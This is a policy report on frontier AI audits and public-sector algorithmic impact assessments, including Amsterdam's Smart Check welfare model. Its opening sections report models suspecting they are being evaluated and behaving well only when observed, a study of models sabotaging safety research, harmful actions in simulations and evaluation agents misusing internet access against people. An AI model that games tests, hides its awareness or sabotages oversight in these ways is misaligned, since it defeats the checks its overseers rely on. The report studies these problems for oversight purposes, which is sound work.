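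An auditor with access to a model's internals can use software to calculate which changes to a question would push the model towards a harmful answer, then test those changes instead of guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model slightly to check whether it still has abilities that its refusals hide. However, researchers do not yet understand large models' internal calculations well enough to confirm from them that a model is safe.

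Company records can show what testing cannot, for example that the developer trained the model on the test questions, that it dropped an evaluation after a bad result, or that managers overruled the safety team. But records can mislead if the company chooses which ones to hand over.

Even a government institute does not always get the same access from every company. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at the UK institute, placed four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants and tested whether the models would try to sabotage safety research. They could read the full written reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5, so they had less evidence about why GPT-5 acted as it did.

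Brundage and colleagues divided this range of access into four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how much to trust an audit. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust and examine risks across the whole organisation. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

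The proposal recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so no audit available today could rule out that a determined company had misled its auditors. The same limit applies to any such audit announced by the six companies in the US accord.

### Models that suspect they are being tested

All of these tests rely on a model behaving the same way in the test as in use, an assumption that is getting weaker. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

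Anthropic had earlier found such thoughts in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests of Mythos Preview, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The thoughts were most common in scenarios about loss of control, such as resisting shutdown. The two figures come from different tests, so they do not show that suspicion has tripled.

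Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test cases and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 2% of cases where it suspects nothing. In 1,000 test cases, it would suspect nothing in only 40, so the evaluator would expect 0.8 failures and have a 45% chance of seeing none. The model could pass and then misbehave in about 20 of every 1,000 cases once it was in use and suspected nothing.

The finding does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. A model can consider that it may be in a test and still act as it otherwise would. But the test cannot distinguish a well-behaved model from one that behaves well only when observed. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in tests and act differently after release. It expects more capable models to be better at hiding their awareness of being tested.

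This problem has already made one set of results hard to interpret. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A regulator could not tell from the two percentages alone which explanation is right.

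Evaluators can respond by making tests more realistic, but that is also risky. The UK's AI Security Institute gave its agents internet access so they would have a real attacker's tools, and the agents used it against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned the evaluations. By October it could resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

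An auditor with access to a model's internals could also try to suppress the signals linked to suspicion and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Reading the model's written reasoning also helps, as long as it reflects what drives the model's actions. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

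The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that control should depend less on tests before launch and more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. That seems right for the most capable models. The benefit model only produces a score, so a test on closed files is still good evidence about it.

### Should the law require these audits?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law for the leading AI companies. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

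The events of September 2026 support such a law, although they involve Amodei's own company. When testing depends on consent, a developer can withdraw a model just when outsiders most want to examine it. Evaluators who fear losing access also have a reason to be lenient. A legal right of access would remove both problems, and a careful company would no longer lose time to a rival that skips the tests.

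One objection is that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). An established company can also pay for evaluators and withstand a three-month delay more easily than a start-up can. That concern is fair if the threshold stays at a fixed amount of computing, because more small developers will pass it each year. A threshold that moved with the most capable models would exempt most of them, but it would not stop the largest companies from lobbying for tests that their own models pass.

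Companies also worry about exposing their secrets. A stolen copy of a model's parameters could be worth billions, and a detailed account of its weaknesses would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors see the most sensitive material on company premises under strict confidentiality agreements. Financial auditors and potential buyers of companies already work this way. This protects the secrets reasonably well, but the public must trust an auditor whose evidence it cannot see, so the auditor's independence matters even more than it does for hiring tools.

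The shortage of experts is harder to solve, because AI companies want to hire the same people who can test these models. The chairs of the Code wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They pointed to the UK institute, which recruited from leading AI companies by hiring quickly and paying well above normal government salaries. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to inspect them, modelled on the PCAOB, the US board that inspects financial auditors.

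A law that required thorough audits of every covered model next year would probably produce many poor audits, which is a reason to start with the few companies whose models are most capable, where level 2 audits are feasible. The risk of poor audits is a weaker reason to let those companies decide whether to grant access, because a right to test models is useful even to a regulator with only enough staff to use it a few times a year.

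## Whether assessments change systems: trials, field cases and costs, 2021 to 2026

People who argue about whether these duties work often mean different things by "work". A minister may count published assessments, while a claimant wants to know whether fewer people wrongly lose their benefits. The rows of this table are ordered from the most evidence to the least.

| What "effective" could mean | What would show it | What researchers have measured |
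|---|---|---|
| The document exists | A count of published assessments or audits | Counts for Canada, the UK and New York City |
| The document is accurate | An independent test of the same system | A few systems |
| The system changed or stopped | Versions of the system from before and after | A handful of well-documented cases |
| Fewer people suffered harm | Outcomes with and without the duty | Apparently nothing yet |

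An assessment that succeeds in one sense may fail in another. Suppose the welfare agency publishes an accurate assessment of the benefit model, and the vendor retrains the model until it errs twice as often on psychiatric claims as on other claims, down from four times as often. If caseworkers then trust the score more and read fewer files, just as many people could lose their benefits.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

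The best-documented case is Smart Check, a model that the city of Amsterdam began designing in 2019 to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants, summon them and visit their homes, but a flag did not mean refusal. The city gave journalists several versions of the model and results from live use. The journalists published their analysis in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and told the story behind it in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

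Amsterdam followed most of the usual advice on responsible AI. It carried out a human rights assessment and tested for bias. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

City staff first presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent recipients' interests. The council's feedback led staff to use fewer variables and drop age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to end the experiment, but the city went ahead. The council had argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using the algorithm was disproportionate.

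Officials also had to choose a measure of fairness. They compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the model flagged by mistake, because a needless investigation is itself a burden. For the first model, that share was 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants, about 30% higher than the 13.7% for Dutch applicants. But among the people it flagged, 33.3% of non-Dutch applicants and 39.6% of Dutch applicants were flagged by mistake, so by that measure it treated Dutch applicants worse. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, closing one of these gaps tends to widen another.

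| Stage | Wrongful flags by nationality | Wrongful flags by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers without the model | More for Dutch applicants | More for women |
| First model, tested in 2022 | 30% more for non-Dutch applicants; almost double for non-Western nationalities | 14% more for men |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | Almost equal | Still more for men |
| Live pilot, 2023 | More for Dutch applicants | 22% more for women |

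To correct the first model, the city changed how much weight each past case had in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had deserved investigation and more to those who had not, and did the opposite for Western applicants. This nearly closed the gap by nationality, but Lighthouse Reports found that it widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined.

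In the pilot, the model processed nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, was no better at finding real problems, and showed the opposite bias from the first version. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the model's cut-off was probably too low. That would explain the high number of flags, but not why the bias reversed.

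Some of the reversal could be chance. If, hypothetically, the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 50 men and 61 women, that 22% gap would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. The two published accounts also disagree about whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications in parallel. If caseworkers did not, the city had no direct comparison between the model and its staff.

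The pilot's manager wanted about 12 more months of testing. But the team could not rule out that the model discriminated, and in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician responsible for welfare, ended the pilot. He later said that a pilot with "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

The human rights assessment and the expert approvals had let this system through. It was stopped by a measurement on live cases, seen by a politician who would have to answer for the result. Before the pilot, the City of Amsterdam had stated in the Dutch algorithm register that the model treated most groups more equally than the existing process and judged applications better than a staff member. The city had tests to support this statement, but it proved wrong in live use.

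It is doubtful whether stopping Smart Check left applicants better off. The city went back to caseworkers, whose mistakes disproportionately affected women and Dutch nationals. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on the caseworkers' biases.

### Trials in Dutch public bodies and the NHS

The Dutch interior ministry paid for a broader trial in 2023. Fifteen projects, mostly in municipalities and other public bodies, tried the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), a questionnaire that Utrecht University wrote for the ministry. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard format of five hours, usually spread over two or three days, with three to twenty people in each session.

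Sceptical participants thought better of the exercise afterwards. One said it had revealed things the organisation needed to act on, and participants in some sessions raised ethical objections serious enough for the team to go back to the people responsible for the project. These are signs of change, but the trial aimed to promote the questionnaire and collect feedback on it, not to test algorithms before and after. Groups often had time to discuss data quality and performance only in general terms. A group might therefore spend five hours on the benefit model and identify psychiatric claimants as a concern without counting the model's errors.

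All the participants were volunteers, and the ministry struggled to find enough of them. Utrecht staff also ran some of the sessions they were evaluating, according to the funding note in *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* (2025), a later article on the same pilots.

Organisations that did not volunteer may well do worse. For *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed providers, deployers and experts, and found that many organisations did not know how to assess risks to rights systematically. FRA reported that providers generally knew about privacy and discrimination, but many overlooked other rights. For a benefit claimant, these could include the right to an effective appeal.

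The designers of another trial, in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), used a stronger incentive: access to data. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) proposes a process for teams that want to build AI with medical images from a national collection. Under the institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment user guide* (2022), a team must complete the assessment before it gets the data. The designers reviewed earlier work and interviewed 20 people, according to techUK's *Event round-up*. The trial, as described in the NHS Transformation Directorate's *Governing the use of data for AI*, would include a collection of Covid-19 chest images and have developers engage with patients.

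Refusing data would stop a careless team immediately, whereas a fine might arrive years later. The welfare agency could do the same by withholding its past decisions from the vendor until the vendor produced a sound assessment. However, the 2022 guide is a sample version that was expected to be revised as teams tried it, so it is not evidence that any team changed a model. *AI Impact Assessment* (Andrade and Kontschieder, 2021) describes an earlier trial that Facebook helped to run. It lasted three months, from September to November 2020, which is too short to see effects on the public.

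### What practitioners say

Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) studied more ordinary work in *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, interviewing 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries in early 2025. Twelve had no explicit criterion for judging whether an assessment was good enough. One of them said it was very hard to know whether the answers were accurate without testing. Another pointed out that a template can make people fill in every box without making their answers correct.

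Several interviewees said that organisations often write the assessment as an afterthought, when the design is harder to change. Some interviewees later checked that the promised safeguards existed, but others had little or no way to do so. One said they would stop a project if the project as a whole proved high-risk, and another blocks activities whose risks are too high. Wairimu and colleagues found their interviewees through professional contacts and referrals, so the answers may not represent the profession, and interviewees may have described their own work generously.

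An accurate document can still leave out an important figure. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that guidance for New York's hiring audits does not distinguish between results for each job and results across all jobs. A tool that favours men for engineering posts and women for clerical ones could look balanced in the combined figures.

### Early thinking or protective paperwork

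Selbst wants assessments to prompt early thinking and create a useful record. Both aims depend on the company's cooperation, because only the company has the necessary information. Fining companies for missing assessments will get the documents written but won't make them good. Selbst therefore discusses subtler incentives, such as letting a company skip the full assessment if it uses methods regulators have already judged adequate.

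Scholars of symbolic compliance are more pessimistic, arguing that the paperwork mainly protects the company. Selbst draws on Lauren Edelman's research on how American employers responded to discrimination law. Because the law was vague, employers decided for themselves what compliance looked like, and they set up diversity offices and training courses. Judges then began to treat these as evidence of compliance, even where the workplace was no fairer. Ari Waldman found a similar pattern in privacy law.

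Selbst expects private-sector impact assessments to be vulnerable to this because the rules have to be flexible and are therefore somewhat vague. But business motives can also help. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan argued that companies take privacy more seriously when it is part of their ordinary risk management.

A dated history of design changes would be more useful than a count of documents for judging whether assessments make people think or are mostly paperwork, since both theories predict plenty of documents. If assessments make people think, companies would be expected to alter systems after writing them and before launch, and sometimes to abandon a project. If they are mostly paperwork, the wording will improve while the design stays the same. Researchers could also test many systems independently to see whether those with better assessments make fewer errors.

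The results so far are mixed. Amsterdam removed variables and then dropped its model, while British employers approved data protection assessments with blank risk sections. The ICO closed the Snap case after accepting a better document, without establishing whether teenagers were safer, which fits Edelman's account quite well.

### Why harm is the hardest thing to measure

To show that a duty to assess AI systems prevents harm, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) explains the equivalent problem for a single system, where the answer comes from comparing the decisions people make with and without it. For a duty, researchers would compare organisations that must assess their systems with similar ones that need not.

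No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether assessments change AI systems. The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined AI disclosures by 2,973 companies worldwide. Of the companies that cited the EU AI Act, 47% were headquartered outside the EU, according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). This suggests that the Act influences what companies write, but not that any of them changed a system.

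Testing only the models would not be enough either. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people. For example, an Amsterdam applicant whom the model wrongly flagged might have lost an afternoon or gone weeks without money, depending on the investigator.

A reliable comparison would also need many cases. Suppose a duty reduced the benefit model's error rate among people who qualify from 6.5% to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, researchers would need about 3,800 qualifying claims from agencies with the duty and as many from agencies without it. Doctors would have to recheck the files, because people who never appeal leave no record of the mistake. The agencies might still differ in other ways, such as how much time caseworkers have.

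The EU's postponement could provide a natural experiment. Because older private systems are exempt, researchers could compare the error rates of hiring tools that go on sale just before 2 December 2027 with those of tools released just after. The comparison would be imperfect, since vendors might rush out their weakest tools before the deadline, but planning it in 2026 or 2027 would be much easier than reconstructing the data later.

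### What compliance costs

When it proposed the AI Act in 2021, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification could add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5% and 9% of the system's value.

These figures depend heavily on what a company already does. A vendor that keeps test records and has a quality management system needs to add little, while a start-up with neither has to set up both and could spend far more than €7,000 if it has only one product to spread the cost over. The estimate also predates the fundamental rights impact assessment and the simpler paperwork for smaller companies.

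The Dutch pilots suggest that a rights assessment takes three to twenty people about five hours, or 15 to 100 hours of staff time. At an assumed €60 an hour, that costs roughly €900 to €6,000, excluding preparation and follow-up. Measuring error rates on live cases would cost more. Amsterdam estimated that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, but this covers the whole project, not only the tests. The city had expected the model to save €2.4 million a year, and the tests kept it from relying on that forecast.

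### Whether affected people can take part

Amsterdam consulted benefit recipients more seriously than most organisations do. Of the 21 professionals who discussed this with Wairimu and colleagues, 11 said organisations rarely or never involve the people whose data they use, while five said they did involve those people. Reasons for leaving them out included cost, confidentiality and clients who saw no point in involving them.

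Members of the Participation Council were consulted and changed some details of the model, but they could not stop it. Elected city councillors had little more say, because they learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start. Selbst notes that community groups often lack the money and technical and legal knowledge to take part, and that a single chance to comment does not allow any real exchange.

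The Spanish consumer federation CECU wants the public to participate in the assessments that deployers must make under Article 27 of the EU AI Act. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025) criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. Rights that people can use only after a decision may not be a good substitute for participation. In research described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly.

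Before signing the contract for the benefit model, the agency could pay a group of psychiatric claimants to review the plan, and answer their objections in writing. The claimants would be more likely than the vendor to ask how often the model gets psychiatric claims wrong. If the agency consulted them only after buying the model, it would have a strong reason to make only small changes, as Amsterdam did.

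### Whether publication brings scrutiny

The best-known Dutch challenges did not begin with a published assessment. In February 2020, a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life (OpenGlobalRights, *Hollow rights victories?*). Journalists were able to test Rotterdam's welfare model using information they had requested from the city (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025). Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, so it had no bias results to publish.

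Even in Amsterdam, the journalists asked for the documents in January 2023, before the city submitted Smart Check to the public register that spring. Many organisations publish nothing that could prompt such a request. Of the 21 professionals who discussed publication with Wairimu and colleagues, ten said their assessments were not published and five said theirs were.

Publication can still help, because a lawyer who reads that a model exists knows what to ask for, but a short description gives her little to test. Amsterdam allowed testing without releasing private files. Journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them on its own records and returned only the totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. Under the same arrangement, the agency using the benefit model would have to release four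 numbers: how many qualifying psychiatric and physical claims it had rechecked, and how many of each the model had wrongly marked down.
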